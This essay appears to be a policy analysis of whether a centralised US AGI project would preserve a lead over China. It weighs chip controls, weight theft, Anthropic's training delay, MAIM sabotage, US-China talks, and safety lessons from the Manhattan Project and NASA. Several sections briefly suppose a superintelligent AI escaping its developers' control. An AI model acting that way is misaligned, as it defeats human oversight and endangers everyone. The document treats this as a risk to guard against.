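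A race to the top probably works better for some kinds of safety than for others. A company that publishes a new testing method loses little and may gain staff, but one that delays a model loses customers and perhaps its place among the leaders. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies could keep cutting their investment in safety until even the winner barely benefits from winning. Amodei's own call for coordinated limits suggests he does not expect the race to the top to control the speed of development.

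### How far ahead the United States is

One way to measure the lead is to count the months between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Using this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A more recent calculation, in a reply to Abu Baker (2026) in the LessWrong discussion *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, gives a gap of six months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on Epoch AI's index, and the first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

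Most expert judgements fall close to this. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). In November, Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But these experts have probably seen the same benchmarks, so their agreement is weak extra evidence. Raschka's comparison, which used a different index, put Kimi K3.1 Pro only about three months behind.

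Other measurements suggest the US has almost no lead over China. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent. China Daily is a Chinese state newspaper, but its figure is close to Stanford's.

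Much of the disagreement comes from the units. The Stanford report uses scores from Arena (Fortune, 2026), a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and the results produce ratings much like those in chess. If the best model has a rating of 1,500, a model 2.7 per cent lower is about 40 points behind, and people would prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This small difference in how much people like the answers is weak evidence of which model could do months of difficult research.

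A percentage can also make a long delay look short. Epoch AI found that the highest score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, six months of progress adds 7 points, about 4 per cent of a score near 165. The pace may be changing. In 2026, the average gap between open and closed models on the same index was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimated the corresponding delay at four months, which implies a rise of about 24 points a year. If progress has sped up that much, a one-month lead now means a larger gap in capability than it used to.

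These measurements leave out unreleased models. They also measure the gap while both sides are developing at full speed, but a project that stops for safety needs to know how fast its rival would catch up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question for pacing*, therefore separate China's home-grown capabilities from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips, espionage or distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models, they would catch up more slowly once those models stopped improving, and a six-month lead might last longer than six months.

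### Computing power and chip controls

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one, and Freedom Frequency at roughly seven to one. The AI Futures Project used a ratio of five to one in an analysis that appears to date from 2025. Such estimates rely partly on company spending, which is far higher in the United States. Four American technology companies planned to invest a total of $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings, while Alibaba planned about $53 billion over three years.

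However, a project can train a model only with the computing power it controls, not with its country's total. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI between 5 and 10 per cent, and the Chinese company DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. It warned that China could catch up or even take the lead if it concentrated its chips better than the United States did. Supporters of a merger can also use this argument, since pooling chips is the quickest way to turn a national advantage into an advantage for one project.

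Export controls limit how many chips China could concentrate in one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that they have slowed China substantially despite late and patchy enforcement. But the controls constrain China's AI ecosystem as a whole more than any single training run, which helps explain why Chinese companies can still produce competitive models.

Chinese labs could also get around the controls by renting time on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November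 2026) say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely.

The rule is too recent to have affected any measurement of the lead. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could grow to as much as nine months. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese companies, thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months is possible if the United States and its allies stop distillation and the evasion of chip controls. Such controls lengthen the lead whether or not the American companies merge.

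### What a merger adds and takes away

Pooling chips speeds up research, but less than proportionally, because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, and that at equal capability this might let it work about 1.9 times as fast. Gan assumes a similar relationship, in which four times the computing power doubles the pace. On that basis, three equal-sized labs that merged all their research computing would work about 1.7 times as fast as each did alone. They would gain nearly three months on a rival in the first four months, and almost nine in a year.

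Hadshar and Davidson accept that pooling would help, but they list several effects that might cancel out the benefit. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than a company, and it might have fewer good ideas because fewer independent groups would be trying them out. The merger would also take time, as teams moved to new sites and learned each other's software. China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps more efficiently, or by trying to slow the American one.

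They also raise a political problem. A lead helps with safety only if someone is willing to use it to slow down, and a government that creates a project to beat China may find it harder to slow down at the critical moment, even with a longer lead than the separate companies would have had.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that faster development leaves researchers less time at each level of capability, so they have made less progress on safety when they reach the next one. If a project races to build a lead and then uses it to pause, the pause has to make up for that lost progress as well. The counter-argument is that safety research is more useful on advanced models than on weak ones, so the best plan may be to hurry at first and slow down near the end.

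### One target instead of several

Someone who steals a project's model weights can erase its lead overnight. Parrack says distillation or copied algorithms could also let China close much or all of the gap, and he thinks frontier labs are not on course to withstand attacks by a determined state without help. So the people running a poorly protected project do not really know how far ahead they are.

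A single project should be easier to protect than several, other things being equal. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money, and better access to government expertise than any one company. But some of the ways an attacker could get in increase with the number of people and buildings. Three labs with 100 staff each have 300 people whom a foreign agency could bribe or deceive. If the government merges them and then expands the project to 1,000 people, it has two fewer security systems to defend but more than three times as many people who could be targeted.

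A merged project is also a more attractive target for theft, because one theft yields the work of all the former companies. Rivals might therefore try harder and sooner, before the project had finished its defences, although a model stolen early would be weaker than one stolen later. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger is more likely to stop criminals and smaller states than to stop China, which has the resources and the strongest motive.

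If, to use invented numbers, three companies each had an independent 20 per cent chance of losing their weights to China, the chance of at least one theft would be 49 per cent. Since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, the weights of any of them would give China most of what it wanted. A merged project would therefore be safer as long as its own chance of theft was below 49 per cent, even if that was much higher than any one company's. But the government could instead pay for or require better protection at each company. If that cut each company's risk to 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 14 per cent, and a merged project would be safer only if its own risk was below that.

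Secrecy also helps against distillation, since a project that sells no access to its models gives rivals no answers to train on. But withholding access conflicts with Hadshar and Davidson's proposal that a single project should have to share its models with private companies.

### An illustrative sum

An assessor can combine these effects in months. The starting figure of six is the latest result on Epoch AI's index, and the other figures are guesses:

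6 (present lead) + 3 (pooled computing power) − 2 (merging, bureaucracy and lost innovation) − 3 (a faster rival) − 2 (stolen weights) = 2

On these guesses, the merger turns a lead of six months into one of two. The last deduction is an average, though. Before theft, the project has four months. If it has an even chance of losing its weights, and a theft would wipe out the whole lead, it ends up with either four months or none. Separate companies can suffer thefts too, so a fair comparison has to include that risk on both sides:

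| Arrangement | Lead without theft | Chance of theft | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merger | 6 months | 50% | 3 months |
| Merger, faster rival | 4 months | 50% | 2 months |
| Merger, faster rival, better security | 4 months | 20% | 3.2 months |
| Merger, rival keeps its present pace | 7 months | 50% | 3.5 months |
| Merger, rival keeps its present pace, better security | 7 months | 20% | 5.6 months |

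The result depends mostly on security and the rival's speed, and much less on how bureaucratic the project is. Better security can only just make up for a faster rival. The calculation overstates the harm from theft, because a thief with far fewer chips could not run or improve the stolen model as quickly as its owner. It also overstates how well separate companies would do, because they can use the national lead for safety only if something, such as a common limit, stops them from racing each other.

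Export controls should be included in the same calculation. If the November rule widened the gap from six months to nine, it would add as much time as pooling computing power does here, without any of the drawbacks of a merger.

People disagree sharply about whether a few months would be enough. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a post for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. He concludes that this probably requires an agreement with China, because the American lead is far shorter than that. No row in the table reaches one year. The third premise is therefore easiest to defend if alignment is easy enough to complete with a few months of work.

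Still, a few months could do a lot of good at the right moment. In Gan's baseline, progress accelerates so much that the second half of it takes only about three of the 18 months, and he assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those three months. A project that used a six-month lead then would have nine months for the most dangerous stretch instead of three. A rival following the same path six months behind would be only about 30 per cent of the way along when the leader could first have finished. But it would cover the remaining 70 per cent in the next six months, so a project that waited too long would lose its lead very suddenly.

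### How Anthropic spent six weeks

Late in 2026, Anthropic gave up part of its lead by postponing the training of a model. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the explanation of Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, that the company had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

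Anthropic's decision to delay one training run was a real sacrifice, because competitors could use the time to overtake the company. But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the decision will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues, so its researchers can still improve their methods and use existing models to work faster.

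Amodei also announced an experiment that may allow more time for safety, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for its own capabilities research. If the company keeps this up throughout the period of rapid progress, Lifland expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model and finds that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Amodei wants legislation to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which would cause longer delays. But the paper estimates that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months, because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker.

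The delay may still have been worthwhile, since it gave Anthropic six weeks to protect and improve one model before training it. A centralised project could take the same six weeks without worrying about OpenAI or Google. But to delay dangerous capabilities by nearly as long, it would have to restrict its research as well as its training runs. Outside overseers can observe a postponed training run much more easily than they can check what several thousand researchers and their AI systems are doing.

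## How rival states would respond

A project that uses its lead for safety work depends on its rival doing nothing worse than catching up. The rival might instead speed up its own AI development because the project exists, or attack the project. The case for centralisation addresses these possibilities with its fourth premise, which assumes that an AI race would probably happen whatever one country does.

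Nobody disputes that Chinese and American companies already compete hard to sell AI. The assumption of a race is a stronger claim, that the Chinese state would put national resources into reaching superintelligence first, for the sake of power, even if Washington did not. Chinese models trail American ones by a few months, but this is weak evidence of a state project because commercial competition could also explain it.

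### Reasons to think the rivalry is fixed

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to give its owner military dominance over everyone else, and he argues that no government could let a rival be the only one to have it. A country that stops developing AI would therefore hand the lead to one that continues.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes a race between nations but gives another reason to expect one. Armed forces want the abilities that a voluntary halt would forbid, such as hacking, and without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of working in secret.

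These arguments do not depend on what Chinese leaders currently say, which is their strength. But they apply only to a government that believes superintelligence is coming and would be decisive, because one that doubts either point has little reason to race.

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited this to argue that an American halt would help China. But Alibaba is a company with a cloud business to expand, so its roadmap may reflect commercial aims rather than state policy. In July, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators were also describing a global AI race, with Beijing gaining the upper hand. However, the main example of Chinese success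 was a set of AI partnerships with 28 countries, which suggests a contest for markets and influence more than a race to superintelligence.

### Reasons to think China is not racing

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues argued that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and at least in public, Beijing does not talk or act as if it were trying to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American actors have constructed and promoted almost all of the story about a race for lasting dominance. Technology companies do much of the lobbying and gain from it. Rendall and colleagues add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by allowing some sales of Nvidia's H200, so even the United States has not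 consistently behaved like a country in a race.

Chinese companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of leading models. The Chinese government would be unlikely to allow this if it thought it was close to a decisive weapon, so the practice is some evidence against a hidden programme, which could not be observed directly. The best counter-argument is that openness benefits whichever country is behind, so the policy could change once China caught up.

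The point about chips is now out of date. Washington tightened its chip controls again just before the November summit, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Chinese companies also spend far less on computing than American ones, but the controls limit what they can buy, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference is by choice.

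Chinese rules also suggest that the institutions writing them take the dangers of AI seriously. *GCSP's The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks (2026)*, an opinion piece from a security-policy centre in Geneva, describes Chinese standards with a separate tier for the most advanced systems, and a Shanghai AI Lab framework that requires tests for extreme risks before release. These institutions could still race to develop advanced AI, but more carefully.

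Together, these findings are fairly good evidence that the Chinese state had not begun an all-out race by late 2026. They are much weaker evidence about what China would do later, and Rendall and colleagues themselves warn that Beijing may feel compelled to join a race if the American story becomes widely accepted.

### Whether a national project would start the race

A national project would give Beijing a clearer signal of American intent than the existing companies do. OpenAI and Google's data centres have the obvious innocent purpose of serving customers, which a project that Congress funded to reach superintelligence first would lack. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project, visible from space and dependent on many researchers who are Chinese nationals, would inevitably cause alarm, and that China would not wait for it to succeed.

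The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent for those who want a similar project for AI. Fear of a German bomb drove it, but by 1942 Germany had decided against a full-scale attempt to build one during the war. The Soviet Union did build a bomb, with help from spies inside the American project.

Whether supporters are right that China would race anyway depends on how much an American national project would change the chance of an all-out Chinese effort. If that chance is 30 per cent without the project and 80 per cent with it, only 30 of every 80 races that followed such a project would have happened anyway. If the figures are 70 and 80 per cent, 70 of every 80 would have happened anyway, and the supporters are mostly right. Evidence that China is competing today does not show which case is closer to the truth.

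### Being overtaken

Rendall and colleagues list three dangers of a race. The first is that the United States could lose it. China might merge its own projects in response, or steal the American project's work, and either could eliminate the lead that the American merger was meant to protect.

Supporters answer that a country which refuses to race is even more likely to fall behind. That is true if China would race regardless, but if China would race only in response to the United States, the safest way for the United States to avoid losing is not to start a race. Losing would also be worse after a declared race than after ordinary commercial competition, because China would have spent years treating AI as a weapon to use against the United States.

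### Provoking a war

The second danger is war, because a superintelligent AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power is safe from attack because some of its weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. The most important of these are on submarines and mobile launchers, which are hard to find. A superintelligent AI might locate them all, or design a missile defence that stopped any that survived, and the threat of retaliation would then no longer deter an attack. A rival that expects this has to act before the project succeeds, while it can still threaten to retaliate.

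*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a rival state would probably consider a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, using cyber operations, conventional weapons or, at worst, small nuclear weapons. It might judge that the fighting could be contained and that waiting would be more dangerous than attacking.

A rival state's incentive to attack the project grows as the project gets closer to success. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be as bad as nuclear war, and that a strike would halve the project's chance of success but carry a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If the project has a 10 per cent chance of success, a strike reduces the risk of domination by 5 percentage points but adds a 10-point risk of nuclear war. If the chance of success is 60 per cent, a strike reduces the risk of domination by 30 points and adds the same risk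 of war, so attacking looks like the safer choice.

The political scientist James Fearon disputes the first step. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, living beside a superintelligent rival is unpleasant but survivable. If it is a tenth as bad as nuclear war, then even with a 60 per cent chance of success, the strike removes the equivalent of 3 points of danger and adds 10, so the government has no reason to attack.

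His reply prevents an attack only if leaders believe it in advance, and Rendall and colleagues point out that even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. The reply also weakens the case for racing, because a superintelligence that cannot overcome nuclear deterrence does not give its owner a decisive advantage over China, which makes coming second less disastrous.

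There is also reason to doubt that anyone would attack deliberately, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and bombing a nuclear-armed country over what its computers are doing would be an extraordinary step. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis as a counterexample, since Washington did risk nuclear war then over a shift in the balance of power.

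Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that were losing an AI race regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game do not have to live with the consequences, so this is weak evidence of how real governments would act.

An unplanned war seems more likely than a calculated strike. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so each side could overestimate its own strength. Armed forces may also automate more decisions to keep up, leaving less time to reconsider. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and was a likely cause of conflict even before AI became a factor.

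### Losing control of the AI

The third danger is that the AI escapes everyone's control, including the winner's. Foreign policy affects how much risk governments will accept, though not how hard alignment is. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent, because they would regard losing to the rival as equally bad.

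A race also makes it harder for the two countries to work together on safety, even though neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A national project could similarly share alignment methods. The comparison is imperfect, because a method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to its owner, whereas permissive action links don't make a bomb more powerful.

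### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman combine these dangers into a single objection. They grant the two assumptions that make a race attractive: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, China also understands the threat an American project would pose and has a strong reason to stop it.

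They consider three ways the United States might escape an attack:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no race to win.
- The project might stay secret. Its electricity use, supply chains and missing researchers would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win. It would then have no need to attack, but the race would have to be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

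Of the ways a rival might respond, the use of force is the most damaging to the case for centralisation. Centralisation needs a comfortable lead for safety work, but by Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, that lead would convince Beijing that it could not win by competing. Better security does not help, because if China cannot keep up by stealing the project's work, it has more reason to use force.

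The trap also applies to loss of control. The argument is that a state can gain a decisive advantage only if progress is very fast, because other states would otherwise catch up or interfere. Fast progress also leaves the least time to develop methods of control, so the more someone believes a decisive advantage is possible, the more they should fear losing control of the AI. Even a superintelligence that stayed under control would risk concentrating power at home.

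The argument depends on holding both beliefs fully. Someone who thinks AI will give the leader a large but not decisive advantage can avoid the trap and still coherently favour a national project, but has to give up much of the urgency in Aschenbrenner's case.

### A question of trust

If both sides would lose from a race, they might still be unable to avoid one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence is a trust dilemma instead, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does too. Their illustrative scores for one state are below, arranged to match their explanation, because the printed table swaps two of them:

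| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. On these scores, a state needs very little trust in its rival for holding back to be the better choice, and inspections could be far from perfect.

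The result depends on the score of 2 for racing alone. A government that thought it could keep control and avoid attack might put that score at 9, and would then need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would cooperate. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough to justify cooperating. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation therefore relies on leaders agreeing with them about how dangerous winning would be.

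Roussel and colleagues treat that view as a variable. In their model, two states each choose either to race, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, or to pause, which removes the risk. They find four possible outcomes: both states pause willingly, both race, they face the trust dilemma, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it.

Whether a state does better to pause or race depends on how bad it considers a catastrophe and how bad it considers a rival's win. In a simplified case, two equally strong states both pause, and each has an even chance of winning safely later. If a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's win is worth 0, pausing together is worth 0.5. A state that races alone has a 15% chance of catastrophe, which is worth −C, and otherwise wins, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing is better only if C is above about 2.3, meaning the state considers a catastrophe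 more than twice as bad as winning would be good. If a rival's win is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the threshold drops to about 1.3. Anything that makes coming second more bearable, such as a promise to share the benefits, therefore makes a pause easier.

In the full model, racing is most likely when the two sides are nearly level. This supports one of the better arguments for centralisation, which is that a project that widened the American lead might make a pause more stable. The argument would fail if China merged its own projects and closed the gap. Two of Roussel's co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the model also allows for many races in which both sides see the danger and neither stops, so it is not built to favour a ban.

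Trust also requires verification. Arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to check than most weapons, since it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state can keep apart from its military computing. Their argument was more convincing when they wrote it, because the companies closest to superintelligence now train their best models in the same kind of buildings that serve their customers, and satellite images don't show which buildings are used for training.

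### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect rivals to use force against a bid for dominance, but they think the threat of force could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state does not try to build a superintelligence for itself because it expects rivals to disable the project. They would have reason to do so because the project would leave them at the mercy of the state that built the AI, or of the AI itself if that state lost control of it.

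The threat is that rivals would escalate in steps, starting by spying on developers' messages and devices. They could then secretly corrupt the training process so that the finished model underperformed, and later openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come next, followed by wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the early steps to be enough. A state could try to protect itself by building data centres underground, but construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the sites would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

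They think governments would have to maintain this balance by stating in advance which actions they would respond to and how, putting data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Governments should also accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is breaking the rules, so that no state attacks a data centre doing harmless work such as running a chatbot.

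If mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) works, a national project cannot win, because it would be rivals' first target for sabotage. Centralisation makes sabotage easier, since one attack could stop the whole project. It might also make inspection easier, since there would be only one project to watch.

Critics have good reasons to doubt that it would work:

- *Progress is hard to see.* Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities as they count missiles, and that assessments are often wrong. A rival might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. If AI research speeds up sharply near the end, it might have only weeks to notice.
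- *The red line is unclear.* Hendrycks and colleagues say that powerful companies are already running several "AI Manhattan Projects". Those companies have carried on, so either their rivals do not consider them a bid for dominance or the threat is not deterring anyone.
- *The strongest threats are the least believable.* Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two critics whom Rendall and colleagues cite, gave their essay the title *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A missile strike on a nuclear power could start the war that the attacker wants to avoid. Secret sabotage is safer for the attacker, but a state that blames its failed training run on a software fault has not learned to fear anybody.
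- *The damage may not last.* Developers keep copies of their models, and researchers remember what they have learned. A nuclear threat only has to be believed once, but sabotage would have to succeed repeatedly, and each time before the project finished.

These objections partly strengthen the case for a national project. If rivals cannot see what the project is doing, or do not dare attack it, it is safer than Katzke and Futerman suppose. But poor visibility makes an agreement to stop harder to check. MAIM is more convincing as a warning of what a national project might provoke than as a way of keeping the peace.

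### The talks of autumn 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May and agreed to launch talks between officials, which would be the first AI dialogue under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These discussions are the closest thing to a current test of whether rivalry between the two countries rules out cooperation.

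After Trump and Xi's September summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would count. In mid-November, there was still no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

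Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models while continuing to compete (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). BigGo Finance reported that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

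After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

All this suggests that the two countries can cooperate on AI to some extent. Within a few months, they agreed on a list of shared worries and a way to warn each other. But nothing they announced limits training runs, chips or research, or provides for inspections. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions restricts how armed forces use AI, and a country could still honour it while racing to superintelligence. Washington and Moscow set up their own hotline in 1963, but the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than twenty years.

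China may also have other reasons to talk. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS after the May summit, judged that Beijing wanted to buy time and head off new tariffs and export controls. A country with those aims would agree to a dialogue whether or not it intended to race. China's willingness to make a serious concession, such as allowing foreign inspectors into a data centre, would reveal much more about its intentions.

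### Signs that would settle it

| What to watch | Suggests a race would happen anyway | Suggests it depends on Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese computing power | The state pools chips for one project before the United States does | Companies keep their own chips and use them mainly for products |
| Chinese models and research | The state orders leading labs to stop publishing | Labs keep publishing, even when they are close to the frontier |
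| Official plans and budgets | Beijing funds superintelligence as a military goal | Money goes mainly to industrial uses of AI |
| Timing | China speeds up without any new American step | China speeds up soon after American announcements or chip controls |
| The incident channel | Beijing says nothing about a serious accident that later comes to light | Beijing reports accidents that embarrass it |
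| An offer of equal, inspected limits | Beijing refuses, or cheats | Beijing accepts inspections that reveal something it would rather hide |

Washington would learn the most from the offer, because the other signs show only what China does while the United States is still pressing ahead. Washington would give up little by making the offer if the limits took effect only once inspections had begun. The offer would need a deadline, because Beijing could otherwise drag out the negotiations while its companies caught up. If Beijing refused terms that Washington would accept itself, the refusal would be much better evidence for the assumption than anything its supporters have now.

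## Whether a government project would be run safely

A government that starts an AI project to beat a rival will judge the project's managers largely by their speed. Critics therefore expect a security-led project to drop precautions whenever they cost time. Supporters of SA reply that the state has handled dangerous technology before, citing the Manhattan Project, NASA and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA is the least useful comparison, because it mostly pays universities and companies to do research and runs no laboratories itself. The Manhattan Project and NASA did run large and dangerous systems, and historians and official inquiries have examined their decisions closely.

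### Safety in the Manhattan Project

The designers of the first atomic bomb took at least one catastrophic risk seriously. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. They could rely on well-understood physics, and their result left a wide margin of safety. But the people who checked the calculation worked for the project, and the project's laboratory at Los Alamos did not complete its formal report on the question until 1946, a year after the first test.

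In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders writes that he would have opposed the test if the evidence had been much weaker, and that a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe would probably have been too high. He expects AI companies to face a series of such gambles. Ten of them at one in 1,000 each would carry a combined risk of about 1 per cent.

Secrecy made other dangers worse. Workers at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium without knowing what it was for. Emilio Segrè, a physicist from Los Alamos, found them handling it in ways that could eventually have started a chain reaction. The army had told the plant how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that far less could start a chain reaction when dissolved in water. Richard Feynman recalled that officers let him explain the physics to the plant's engineers only after he warned that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility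 for the plant's safety.

Before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, its staff made plans to evacuate nearby residents but did not warn them. Fallout drifted over ranches, and the army announced that an ammunition store had exploded. Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, then told General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, that another such test would need a site with nobody living within about 150 miles. Warren's office was a real safeguard, but he answered to Groves, who wanted a result in time for President Truman's meeting with Stalin.

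Scientists who objected to using the bomb had little influence. As *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recounts, the committee that advised Truman consulted four physicists, who were not full members and whose advice was not binding. Other scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard, but it did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima. Several participants later concluded that bad intelligence about Germany had made the project less careful than it should have been. Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb, but hardly anyone else did.

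The project controlled risks best when its own physicists could calculate them. It was much worse at protecting workers who did not know what they were working on and residents who did not know what they were living near.

### Two shuttle accidents

NASA worked largely in public, in peacetime and with a dedicated safety staff, so it is a better test of whether an ordinary government agency can resist pressure to hurry. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up soon after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past the O-rings, rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets.

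The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference about the launch, held the day before. It also reported that the managers who made the final decision did not know that the contractor had first advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), or that the contractor's engineers still objected after its managers changed their minds.

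NASA had plenty of warning. It found a problem with the O-rings in this type of joint on only one of the first nine shuttle flights, but on more than half of the next 16. Nobody in the safety programme analysed the trend. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At two of the main shuttle centres, many safety officers reported to the managers whose work they checked. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA and its contractor had come to treat the faulty joint as "an acceptable flight risk".

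The commission told NASA to set up an independent safety office with authority over the whole agency. NASA created the office, but safety staff at NASA's centres still got much of their funding from the programmes they oversaw. In February 2003, Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch, and another seven people died.

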